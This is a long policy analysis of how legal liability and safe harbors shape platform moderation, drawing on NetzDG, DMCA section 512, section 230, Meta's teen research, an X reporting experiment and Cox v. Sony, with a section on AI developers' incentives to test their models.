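In the first reports from the platforms, a large majority of complaints were rejected, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. Twitter acted on only about 11 percent, so the reports didn't look like mass deletion. When platforms did act, they mostly did so within a day. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist material online, announced its own study of the law under a headline that included the words "No Threat of Over-Blocking".

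These figures can't settle the question, because a platform that rejects nine complaints in ten may still be wrong to accept the tenth. Platforms also remove a great deal under their own rules, which can prohibit lawful speech. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reproduces data on comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube during two weeks in 2023. In Germany, about 99 percent of them were legal. But the share was also high in Sweden (about 95 percent) and in France (88 to 92 percent), where the Constitutional Council had struck down a law like Germany's NetzDG. The data also include comments deleted by the people who wrote them, so they are weak evidence of NetzDG's effect.

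The strongest evidence on what the law achieved comes from *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024). The researchers collected tweets containing the German word for "refugee" and used a Google algorithm to score how offensive each one was. They then compared users who had posted the most offensive tweets before the law with all other users. Once the fines took effect, the first group's scores fell by 19 percent relative to the others. Some of this drop reflects deleted posts, since the researchers could see only tweets that had survived.

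The effect seems to have extended offline. The researchers measured each town's exposure to hateful posts by how many people there followed the far-right party AfD on Facebook. Attacks and other incidents against refugees fell by 1 percent more for each standard deviation of exposure, but attitudes toward refugees didn't improve. The decline in incidents was about twice as large for those with several perpetrators as for those with one, which suggests that the law made attacks harder to organize online.

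Jiménez Durán and colleagues also looked for signs that the law had discouraged legitimate debate. Users didn't withdraw from controversial political subjects in general, but they paid less attention to refugees and terrorism than before. The number of people using the affected platforms rose by about 8 percent. The researchers caution that any loss of free speech is hard to measure with this kind of data, so their study is better evidence that the law reduced hate than that lawful posts were unaffected.

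NetzDG may have caused less over-removal than section 512 because wrongly rejecting a single complaint was less risky for platforms. *Germany's NetzDG* (Counter Extremism Project and CEPS, 2019) explains that platforms faced fines for systemic failure to delete illegal content. A network could therefore reject a weak complaint without risking a €50 million fine over that one decision, while a host that wrongly rejects a copyright notice can be sued over a single file. The two laws differ in many other ways, including who complains and about what, so this is only a likely explanation.

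### Large platforms went further than the law required

In section 512's first decade, people wrote most takedown notices and other people read them. Google received 4,275 notices in 2009. By then copyright owners had begun to hire firms whose software searched the web for infringing copies and generated complaints automatically. In 2012 Google received 441,370 notices containing more than 54 million requests. By early 2016 it was receiving between 17 and 21 million requests a week.

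Copyright owners' software sent more notices than any staff could read, so large services built software to process them and had people review only a small fraction. Many set up "trusted sender" programs that removed material with little or no checking, and some let copyright owners delete files themselves. One enforcement firm could do this at 18 file-hosting services.

Automation also let senders repeat old mistakes on a large scale. In the 2013 data, one firm sent 57,555 takedown requests for links to file-sharing sites that had shut down the year before. These requests did little harm to speech, but they show that some senders barely checked what they sent.

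A few platforms went beyond notices and began to screen uploads. YouTube's Content ID is the best-known example. A copyright owner supplies a recording, and the system turns it into a "fingerprint," a set of numbers that describes how the recording looks or sounds. The system compares new uploads with these fingerprints and can recognize a copy even if someone has changed its pitch or compressed it differently. The copyright owner can block a matching video, leave it up and collect the advertising revenue, or review matches case by case.

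Section 512 requires none of this. A federal appeals court refused to make the video host Veoh keep removed files from reappearing, because that would have shifted the job of finding infringements from copyright owners to hosts. Yet a service that had installed a filter told Urban and colleagues that relying on the act alone left a "potentially catastrophic" risk. Calfee and Craswell's model predicts this excess caution when the law is uncertain. Years of lawsuits over the safe harbor's conditions brought back some of the uncertainty it was supposed to remove.

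Filters also have advantages for users. A match on Content ID doesn't count as a strike, and a copyright owner that can earn money from a video has a reason to leave it online. But software is poor at recognizing fair use, and the system lets the copyright owner make the first decision. The act gives users no right to challenge a filter, so whether they can appeal depends on the platform's terms of service.

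Only nine of the 29 services that Urban and colleagues studied used heavy automation or filters, although those nine included some of the dominant companies in their fields. The others typically received dozens or hundreds of notices a year and had people read them. Most had one to three full-time employees for the work, and some very large services needed less than one.

These smaller operations worried that the largest companies' practices would become the standard for everyone. They had heard that Content ID cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and they feared that a court might one day treat filtering as a condition of the safe harbor. A rule that is the same for every company can still favor the largest ones if it becomes expensive to follow.

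The system also discouraged disclosure. The act doesn't require anyone to publish notices or report how they responded, and by the end of 2015 only a handful of companies had published figures on copyright removals. Services most often cited cost as the reason, but several also feared that publishing would attract automated notices or lawsuits, and one said the risk of being sued was part of why it didn't issue a report. As a result, services knew little about how others handled difficult cases, which made some of them even more cautious.

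### What the system achieved

Despite these problems, nearly everyone who used section 512 wanted to keep it. Services told Urban and colleagues that they "live or die" by the safe harbor. Without it, they might have had to check every upload before publishing it, so some over-removal after a complaint may be acceptable if it lets people publish without asking permission. Erickson and Kretschmer think the growth of businesses built on users' photos and videos suggests that the law supported innovation, as Congress intended.

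Notice-and-takedown gave copyright owners a remedy far cheaper than a lawsuit. By June 2021 they had asked Google to remove more than 5 billion search results. They also said takedowns, along with education and automated tools, had some success on sites that obey the law.

The public may have benefited when copyright owners chose not to have uploads removed. Heald (2015), whose work Erickson and Kretschmer review, found 77 percent of a set of older copyrighted works on YouTube, while only 27 percent of *New York Times* bestsellers from the same period were still available as books. Owners seem to have tolerated uploads of old songs that they would never have paid to republish.

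The remedy worked less well against determined pirates. Large copyright owners complained that files reappeared soon after removal and that many foreign sites ignored notices. Independent musicians had to search for copies themselves. The composer Maria Schneider told Congress in 2014 that she spent "countless hours" trying to get her music taken down, mostly without success.

### Fast responses, slow removal

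Removing a post quickly after a complaint does little good if the complaint comes after most of its audience has seen it. Truong and colleagues measured the time from the day a post went up to the day the platform removed it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions in a public database, and the study used about 512,000 of these records from 2024 in which the platform had classified the content as illegal.

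They fitted a curve to each platform's delays. If the average delay is *τ* days, the share of these posts still online after *t* days is about *e*^(−*t*/*τ*). The last column applies that formula to the first week:

| Platform | Records | Average delay (*τ*) | Still online after 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 31% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 80% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 92% |
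| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 95% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 98% |

These averages are probably too low, because the curve gives little weight to the posts that stayed up longest. The platforms also aren't fully comparable. More than 90 percent of YouTube's records were copyright cases, for instance, while TikTok's covered hate speech, privacy violations and other offenses.

To estimate how the delays affected users, the researchers simulated a social network of about 10,000 accounts, with connections based on real Twitter data. The simulated users posted and reshared what they saw, favoring recent, popular posts. At each step, the model deleted some of the illegal posts at a rate that matched a chosen average delay. The researchers then compared the result with a network without removals.

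When removal took less than nine hours on average, it eliminated 95 to 100 percent of the illegal content in circulation and of users' exposure to it. When removal took one day on average, it reduced the number of people who saw illegal content, and the number of times they saw it, by only about 60 percent. Removal that took longer than 46 days made almost no difference to the amount of illegal content in users' feeds. By this measure, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube removed content too late to have any significant effect.

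The simulation applies better to posts that spread through a feed than to a pirated film that people find by searching. A film can attract viewers for years, so deleting it after nine months may still prevent a lot of copying. The simulation also treats illegal posts as being as appealing as other posts. If they are more appealing, delay does even more damage than it does in the simulation.

Most of the delay seems to have come before anyone complained. For 2024, most platforms reported a median response time of under 24 hours after receiving a notice. A stricter response deadline would therefore do little about the weeks when a post circulates unreported. It could also lead to more mistakes, because platforms would have less time to decide whether a post was illegal.

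Platforms became good at responding to notices because their legal protection depended on it. They built web forms, automated queues and special channels for frequent complainants. They could ignore notices that had no legal consequences. One internet provider told Urban and colleagues that it received about 12 million notices a year about customers who shared files. Section 512 doesn't require a company that merely carries traffic to act on such notices, so the provider deleted them after checking that none concerned material it hosted. The main exception is copyright filters, which look for infringing material without waiting for a notice, but platforms usually adopted those under the threat of lawsuits. A frontier developer whose protection depended on fixing reported flaws would probably become similarly efficient at handling reports without getting any better at finding flaws itself.

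## Do companies avoid looking for problems when knowledge brings liability?

A company that is liable only for problems it knows about has a reason not to look for any. Two American libel cases from the 1990s gave online services such a reason, and Congress changed the law soon after the second.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe sold access to online forums, one of which carried a newsletter called Rumorville. The company behind a competing newsletter sued CompuServe over statements in Rumorville that it considered defamatory. A separate firm managed the forum, and CompuServe had no chance to read the newsletter before it went online. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), a federal judge in New York ruled for CompuServe without a trial. In a passage quoted by the Digital Media Law Project, the judge compared the company to a library, bookstore or newsstand, none of which can check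 everything it carries. CompuServe would have been liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements, according to excerpts in the online magazine Phrack.

Prodigy, a CompuServe competitor with at least two million subscribers, advertised itself as a service for families. It published rules for its message boards, ran software that screened posts for offensive language, and contracted with "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. When a user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, the firm sued Prodigy. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of a New York trial court decided that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, and couldn't claim the more limited liability of a bookstore. Prodigy objected that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day. Ain answered that the company's "conscious choice" to exercise editorial control had exposed it to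 more liability than CompuServe faced.

Prodigy would therefore have been safer if it had never deleted a post. Ain responded to the fear that services would now stop moderating by saying that customers might pay enough for a well-kept service to cover the added legal risk, but he offered no evidence for this. Nobody found out whether he was right, because Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit after Prodigy apologized, according to newspaper headlines listed by the Digital Media Law Project, and Congress acted within a year.

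### Section 230

Congress passed section 230 in February 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. The section, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, lists as one of its aims to "remove disincentives" for developing and using technology that blocks or filters content.

Section 230 protects online services in two ways. Subsection (c)(1) bars anyone from treating a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, so a service isn't liable as a publisher for a user's post that it leaves up. Subsection (c)(2) rules out civil liability for removing, in good faith, material that the service considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable," even if the Constitution protects that material. Neither protection applies to federal crimes or changes copyright law, and in 2018 Congress added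 an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims.

Section 230(c)(1) doesn't mention knowledge. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the provision protects a service even after someone has reported a defamatory post. The judges reasoned that liability based on notice would discourage services from screening their own boards, because screening would uncover more possible libels and so expose them to more liability.

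This solved Prodigy's problem, because a service can now look for harmful posts without any legal risk. But it can also find one and leave it up. Its remaining reasons to act are mostly commercial, such as keeping advertisers and users.

### What counts as knowing

Copyright law kept a knowledge trigger. Section 512(c) covers both "actual knowledge" of an infringement and awareness of facts that make an infringement apparent, which lawyers call "red flag" knowledge. Section 512(m) confirms that a host doesn't have to monitor its service to keep its protection.

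These provisions leave open how much a host can know about piracy in general before it has to act. The media company Viacom raised the question when it sued YouTube in 2007. Its suit and a related case concerned about 79,000 video clips. YouTube employees had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of the site's video streams contained copyrighted material.

The Second Circuit held in *Viacom Int'l, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012) that such estimates weren't enough. A host can remove infringing material quickly only if it knows which items to remove, so both actual knowledge and red-flag knowledge must concern specific items. A host has actual knowledge if it believes that a particular clip infringes, and red-flag knowledge if it is aware of facts that would make the infringement in that clip obvious to a reasonable person, whatever the host itself concluded.

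The court also kept a rule against willful blindness. A person is willfully blind if they know that something is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it, and courts treat this as knowledge. According to Bloomberg Law's *Viacom v. YouTube Postscript* (2013), the ruling was the first to apply the doctrine to the section 512 safe harbors. Because of section 512(m), though, the doctrine can't impose a general duty to search. A host would risk its protection if it heard that a certain account was posting stolen films and told its staff not to open them, but would probably keep it if it only assumed that its site contained a lot of piracy and never checked.

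Four years later the same court made red-flag knowledge harder to prove. In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC*, it ruled that a host doesn't have such knowledge merely because an employee watched a video that plays nearly all of a recognizable song. ICLE, a law and economics research center, complains that courts have "essentially collapsed" the red-flag standard into actual knowledge. It argues that hosts have little incentive to prevent piracy, since they can earn money from infringing uploads until the copyright owner sends a notice.

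### The European rules

The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 also protected hosts from liability for illegal content they didn't know about, as long as they removed it quickly once they learned of it. It barred governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. But it had no equivalent of section 230's protection for voluntary screening, so European platforms, like Prodigy, risked liability if they screened content.

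In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace could lose its protection from liability by playing an active role, such as by helping sellers promote their offers. It also said that a marketplace could become aware of illegal activity through its own investigation. A platform might therefore worry that checking its listings would make it look too active or give it knowledge that could expose it to liability.

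The Digital Services Act of 2022 addresses the first worry. Article 6 keeps the protection for hosts and Article 8 keeps the ban on general monitoring duties. Article 7 adds that a service doesn't lose its protection "solely because" it voluntarily investigates illegal content, as long as it does so diligently and in good faith.

However, Article 7 protects only the search. If the platform finds a specific illegal post, it has to remove the post under Article 6 or risk liability. This seems a better compromise than section 230 for the people such posts harm, but a platform that earns money from doubtful material still has some reason not to examine it. The act addresses this for the largest platforms by requiring them to assess the main risks of their services at least once a year.

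### What YouTube did with its knowledge

Internal emails in the Viacom case suggest that YouTube's founders knew about particular clips and chose to wait before removing them. In July 2005, Chad Hurley wanted to reject some Bud Light commercials, but Steve Chen asked to keep them because "another week or two can't hurt." The third founder, Jawed Karim, put all 28 back.

The following month they discussed a CNN clip of the space shuttle. Chen predicted that someone at CNN might see it and tell the company's lawyers, who would send a letter two weeks later, and that YouTube would then take the clip down. As with a cure period that carries no penalty, YouTube lost nothing by waiting for the complaint, and the clip attracted viewers in the meantime.

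Karim later took a more cautious view. In a March 2006 report, he named several well-known television shows that users had posted. He wrote that YouTube had no legal duty to monitor but would benefit from removing content that was "blatantly illegal" and likely to attract criticism.

The Second Circuit held that a reasonable jury could conclude from this evidence that YouTube knew of specific infringements, but it did not find that YouTube had broken the law. It also noted that the clips in the emails might not be among those in the lawsuit. It sent the case back to the trial judge, who ruled for YouTube again in 2013. The companies settled the next year.

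YouTube could estimate how common piracy was across its site because general knowledge carried no legal risk. If Congress had made hosts liable for knowing that piracy was common, YouTube would have had a reason not to make those estimates. Extending liability to general knowledge can make a known problem harder to ignore, but it also makes measuring the problem legally riskier.

### Meta's research on teenagers

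Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, studied the effects of its products on teenagers for years. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on leaked copies of some of that research. State attorneys general investigated, and 29 states sued in 2023, accusing Meta of designing features to addict children and hiding this from the public (Ortutay 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Research showing harm could help the states prove that Meta's reassuring public statements were false.

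There is good evidence that Meta's lawyers tried to change what researchers wrote. In a separate lawsuit, *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), D.C. Superior Court Judge Yvonne Williams examined four internal documents from November 2022 to July 2023. According to the court, researchers passed on legal advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. Another document described lawyers' efforts, prompted by the lawsuits, to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. Meta didn't dispute the messages' accuracy.

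Communications between lawyers and clients are normally confidential. Williams ordered Meta to hand these messages over under an exception for advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. The order required only probable cause, and Williams wrote that the court was not deciding whether Meta had committed any misconduct. Meta said the messages were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

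Other judges have disagreed about the crime-fraud exception. In January 2026 a federal judge in California refused to apply it to certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). The judge found that Meta had not tried to destroy evidence by editing documents, but ordered the company to produce complete versions (Yuan, 2026, *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case*). In May a magistrate judge in the same litigation let some messages in which lawyers had urged changes to a slide deck stay confidential, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of the deck (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*).

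Meta also asked the District's highest court to overturn Williams's order. The court refused in July 2026 because it saw no "clear and indisputable error," according to the U.S. Chamber's *Case Updates* (2026). That test is hard to meet, so the refusal doesn't mean the judges agreed with Williams. In a brief supporting Meta, the U.S. Chamber and other business groups argued that the order threatened ordinary legal advice.

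Some accusations go further than the documents in the Williams order. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called the claims nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies in that division since 2022, including some on youth safety. In *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), school districts alleged that Meta had stopped a study once early results suggested that people felt less depressed and anxious after a week without Facebook. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed.

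Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion to end the federal trial and settle the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement meant that a jury, which might have resolved some of these questions, did not decide them. The payment is about 8 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue, large enough for other companies to notice that internal research can lead to expensive liability, although the states also had other evidence and claims, including one about collecting young children's data.

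Neither Meta nor YouTube chose complete ignorance. YouTube's founders knew about some of the clips and left them up. Meta kept doing research while its lawyers tried to limit what the research would show in court. These cases show that companies can respond to liability by waiting or by editing their records, but not how many companies decided not to look. Such companies are underrepresented in court records because a company that never investigates a danger has no emails or slide decks about it to find.

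### Would AI developers stop looking?

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) consider a developer's liability when its model defames someone, helps with a crime or encourages self-harm. They worry that the law could reward developers for knowing less about their models' problems.

Many legal claims over speech depend on the speaker's state of mind. A public figure who sues for defamation, for example, must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A developer may be liable if it knows its model keeps making a particular false accusation and does nothing, but may not be if it knows only that the model sometimes makes things up. Henderson and colleagues cite the Viacom ruling as an analogy and conclude that developers might try to avoid liability by "not inquiring into what their model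 says or why."

Fixing a flaw can create evidence too. Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives dangerous medical advice and retrains it to stop. The retraining makes injuries less likely but also proves that the developer knew about the danger, which would help anyone the model later injures to sue. US federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent. But the rule doesn't cover injuries that happen after the repair, which matter most if the retraining only partly worked.

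Section 230 might recreate the Prodigy problem for AI. A developer whose system only quotes other people's web pages could be immune from liability for those quotes. If the developer trains the system to rewrite the pages and leave out the harmful parts, the output becomes partly the developer's own, and the developer may lose that immunity. Henderson and colleagues think courts should read subsection (c)(2) broadly enough that a good-faith effort to remove false speech doesn't increase a developer's liability.

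Their larger proposal is to stop considering state of mind in defamation cases over AI output. A developer would be liable only if it had failed to use standard practices for reducing false statements, and developers that follow best practices would have a safe harbor. A developer would then gain nothing by not knowing about problems, if the practices included looking for them.

The argument is plausible, but it describes incentives and isn't evidence that developers have stopped looking for problems. It also applies to some harms better than others. If someone steals a model's weights because of poor security, the victims would probably sue for negligence, which wouldn't require them to prove that the developer knew about the weakness.

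In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a developer's work on a known problem helped it in court. A radio host sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that the company's general awareness that ChatGPT makes mistakes didn't prove it knew this statement was false or was reckless about it. OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users also counted in its favor.

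In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide used the company's monitoring data against it, alleging that its software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but that the conversations continued. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and pointed out that the chat history also contained more than 100 suggestions to seek help. If OpenAI had not monitored the conversations, the family could not have cited the flags, but they would still have had the conversations and could have argued that a careful company would have monitored them.

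### Negligence and the commercial reasons to test

Ignorance is a weak defense under negligence law if a careful company would have found the problem. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a famous 1973 product liability case, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker who had become ill after decades of exposure to asbestos. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said that they must test their products as thoroughly as the danger requires. The evidence suggested that none of the manufacturers had tested how their products affected insulation workers, and this counted against them.

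A similar rule for AI would make it risky not to test, but an injured person would have to show that a reasonable test would have revealed the flaw, which is difficult if nobody has run one. The threat of liability may also come too late to change a developer's plans, since asbestos makers sold their products for decades before the court's decision. It isn't settled how far product liability applies to what a chatbot writes, although a federal judge in Florida let claims over the design of one chatbot app go ahead in 2025.

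Developers also test their models because they want to sell them. A business won't pay for a coding assistant that deletes its files, and a developer can't fix such failures without finding them. Henderson and colleagues describe searching for harmful output as a widespread practice. OpenAI published embarrassing results in 2023, when it reported that early versions of GPT-4 had readily answered questions about how to launder money and how to kill as many people as possible with only a dollar. But disclosing a flaw in an early version is easier than disclosing one in the product that customers are using.

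Commercial testing is less likely to cover rare flaws that would mainly hurt outsiders. Texas gives companies another reason to look for problems by offering a defense to those that find violations through their own testing. California instead requires developers to have a framework, but each developer writes its own, so it has a lot of influence over which tests it will have to run.

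## What happens when there is little liability behind a safe harbor?

A company that would seldom lose a lawsuit anyway has little reason to meet a safe harbor's conditions. If meeting them costs $2 million a year, a company that expects to pay $10 million a year in damages without the safe harbor will do so, but one that expects to pay $500,000 won't.

Researchers can seldom test the effect of liability by itself, because a new law rarely changes only a company's liability. An experiment on the social network X came close, because users could report the same picture under two rules, only one of which had a legal threat behind it.

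### Two ways to report the same picture

In 2024 no federal law required American platforms to remove sexual pictures posted without the consent of the person in them, and section 230 generally protected a platform that left them up. But section 230 doesn't protect platforms from copyright claims, so someone who had taken the picture of themselves could send a copyright notice, and a platform that ignored it risked heavy damages.

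Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the two routes in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. They used AI to generate nude images of five women who don't exist, then used facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five images from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts.

The team reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts through X's copyright form, and the 25 posts from the other accounts through its form for non-consensual nudity. In the copyright reports the sender claimed to own the photo, and in the nudity reports the sender claimed to be the person in it. In every report, the sender asked X to remove the photo immediately. The copyright reports also contained some legal statements, because in a trial run X had responded to a shorter version by asking for more information.

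X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours. Removal took 20.3 hours on average and about 13 at the fastest. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the 25 images in the nudity group during the next three weeks. It also neither suspended nor notified the accounts that had posted those images, although its policy called for the immediate and permanent suspension of anyone who originally posts such images.

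This was a small study of one platform, and the 50 reports weren't fully independent. X handled the copyright reports in batches, removing all the images of one invented woman within minutes of each other. But even if each account counts as a single observation, a random division of the ten accounts would have only a 1 in 252 chance of producing such a clean split.

Differences between the two procedures are a bigger concern than chance. X's nudity form asked for official identification and its copyright form didn't, so X may have set the nudity reports aside because it couldn't verify the sender. The team also filed the nudity reports first and the copyright reports a week later. The accounts were new and the posts had only about eight views each, so X might have acted faster on a nudity report about a picture that was spreading. Other platforms may take their nudity rules more seriously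 than X did.

Liability still seems the best explanation for most of the gap. The copyright claims were groundless too, since US law generally recognizes no copyright in an image made entirely by AI, yet X honored every one. At least in this test, X had a working system only for complaints that could lead to a lawsuit.

### A duty to remove within 48 hours

Congress has since created a penalty for ignoring reports of non-consensual nudity. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, also made it a federal crime to publish such images, whether real or AI-generated, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. In an early case, federal prosecutors in Ohio accused a man of harassing women with sexual images of them that he had made with AI.

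Platforms had a year to set up a reporting process. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The duty to remove copies matters because, in trial runs by Qiwei and colleagues, X deleted only the reported copy, even when the same account had posted a duplicate. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, but victims can't sue a platform under the act.

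The 48-hour rule is a duty, not a condition of a safe harbor, so it applies regardless of what a platform would otherwise owe. A host can forgo section 512's protection if it thinks the protection isn't worth the trouble, but it can't opt out of the 48-hour rule. The pressure on platforms to comply depends instead on how often the commission enforces the rule.

Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation expect the act to cause over-removal. A person who requests removal must state a good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual, but not under penalty of perjury. The act gives the person who posted the image no counter-notice procedure, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. As under section 512, a platform therefore risks less by wrongly removing an image than by wrongly leaving it up, and the deadline leaves less time to check. The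 Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had long campaigned for a federal ban on such images, also criticized the removal provisions as open to misuse.

The threat of prosecution doesn't seem to have deterred the people who post deepfake pornography. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and about a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for this material, closed after a service provider withdrew. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) treats the two events as one shock and looks for its effects on three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. One is the message board 4chan, and the researchers don't name the other two, to avoid sending them visitors.

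The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate how much deepfake activity each site would have had without the shock. The estimate was a weighted mix of activity in the site's sections for other kinds of pornography, which had risen and fallen with activity in its deepfake section before the shock. Actual deepfake activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites and kept growing, and the researchers saw no sign that the sites were removing anything.

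The study can't separate the law's effect from that of MrDeepfakes' closure, which probably sent some of its users to the other sites. Better AI tools may also have made deepfakes more common relative to other pornography, and on one site the increase began before the House vote. More importantly, the data end more than seven months before the removal duty began to apply. They show how anonymous posters reacted to a criminal law they may not have expected anyone to enforce against them. A company like X, which has revenue and a legal address, could respond quite differently to a civil penalty.

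### Cox v. Sony

Copyright was the effective threat in the X experiment, but in 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court removed most of that threat for internet access providers. The defendant was Cox Communications, which has about six million subscribers. According to *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal file-sharing to individual internet connections. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices.

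Cox warned a subscriber after the second notice, suspended service after further ones, and considered cutting the subscriber off after 13 notices. Sony pointed out that Cox had disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement that the notices identified.

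An earlier ruling had denied Cox the safe harbor for those years because it lacked a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. A jury found Cox liable for infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new decision on damages, but agreed that Cox was liable for continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing. Cox's low number of disconnections suggests that even a billion-dollar liability may have little effect on a company's behavior if it seems remote. Cox would have immediately lost a paying customer with each disconnection, while a lawsuit was only a possibility.

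The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision on 25 March 2026. The case concerned contributory liability, which makes a company responsible for helping someone else infringe. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that contributory liability requires intent. A copyright owner must show either that the provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising its service as a tool for piracy, or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it isn't enough. Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that appeals courts had used a knowledge-based test for more than 50 years.

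Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox wasn't liable, because the evidence didn't show that it meant to help anyone infringe. But she would have left room for claims against a company that deliberately assists particular infringers. She objected that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence." Congress had offered internet providers protection if they took reasonable steps against repeat infringers, and under the new rule they avoid liability without taking any. In one of her examples, a customer tells a provider that his last one cut him off for years of piracy, and the provider can still sell him a connection without any risk of liability.

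A provider could still be liable for promoting piracy, but Sotomayor pointed out that the safe harbor wouldn't protect it in that case. A company that invites infringement can't show that it has reasonably implemented a policy against it. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would no longer do anything.

Thomas answered in a single paragraph that the 1998 act creates defenses and doesn't impose liability. The act also provides that a company's failure to qualify for the safe harbor must not count against its argument that it hasn't infringed. This is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it doesn't answer Sotomayor's point about incentives. *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin*, a commentary from Nova Southeastern University, asks why anyone would need additional defenses if there was no liability to begin with.

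One possible reason is that in 1998 nobody knew how far courts would extend liability for users' infringement, so a safe harbor was valuable as insurance. It lost most of that value for access providers when the Court settled the question in their favor.

Websites that host uploads may still need section 512, because the ruling left vicarious liability in place. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. The appeals court had rejected that claim against Cox because Cox's subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. A site that earns advertising revenue from pirated videos is easier to sue for vicarious liability than Cox was.

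### Have internet providers changed since the ruling?

The lawsuits have changed faster than the providers have. Record labels dropped similar suits against Verizon and Altice, one of which could have led to more than $1.6 billion in damages, according to TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon in Wake*. Another provider, RCN, has asked a court to dismiss what it calls the major labels' last such case, Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*.

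There is little sign yet that providers have stopped acting on notices. In a June opinion article, *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, Bercu (2026) argued that the ruling hadn't weakened providers' commitment to fighting piracy. Bercu was replying to Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, who had told a Senate subcommittee that the ruling left a "hole in the law" and suggested that it had altered incentives, according to *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*. Neither statement is a measurement, and outsiders could easily miss a change because few providers publish how many subscribers they warn or disconnect. If providers do relax enforcement, disconnections will probably fall before warnings do, because an automated warning costs almost nothing.

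The remaining liability still restrains companies that advertise their indifference to piracy. A Ukrainian hosting company promoted "DMCA Ignored" services and, according to the broadcaster DISH, ignored more than 500 takedown notices. After the Cox ruling, it asked a federal judge in Seattle to cancel a $42 million judgment against it, but the judge refused, as Van der Sar describes in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*. A company can probably avoid this risk by keeping quiet about its policy, without doing anything more about piracy.

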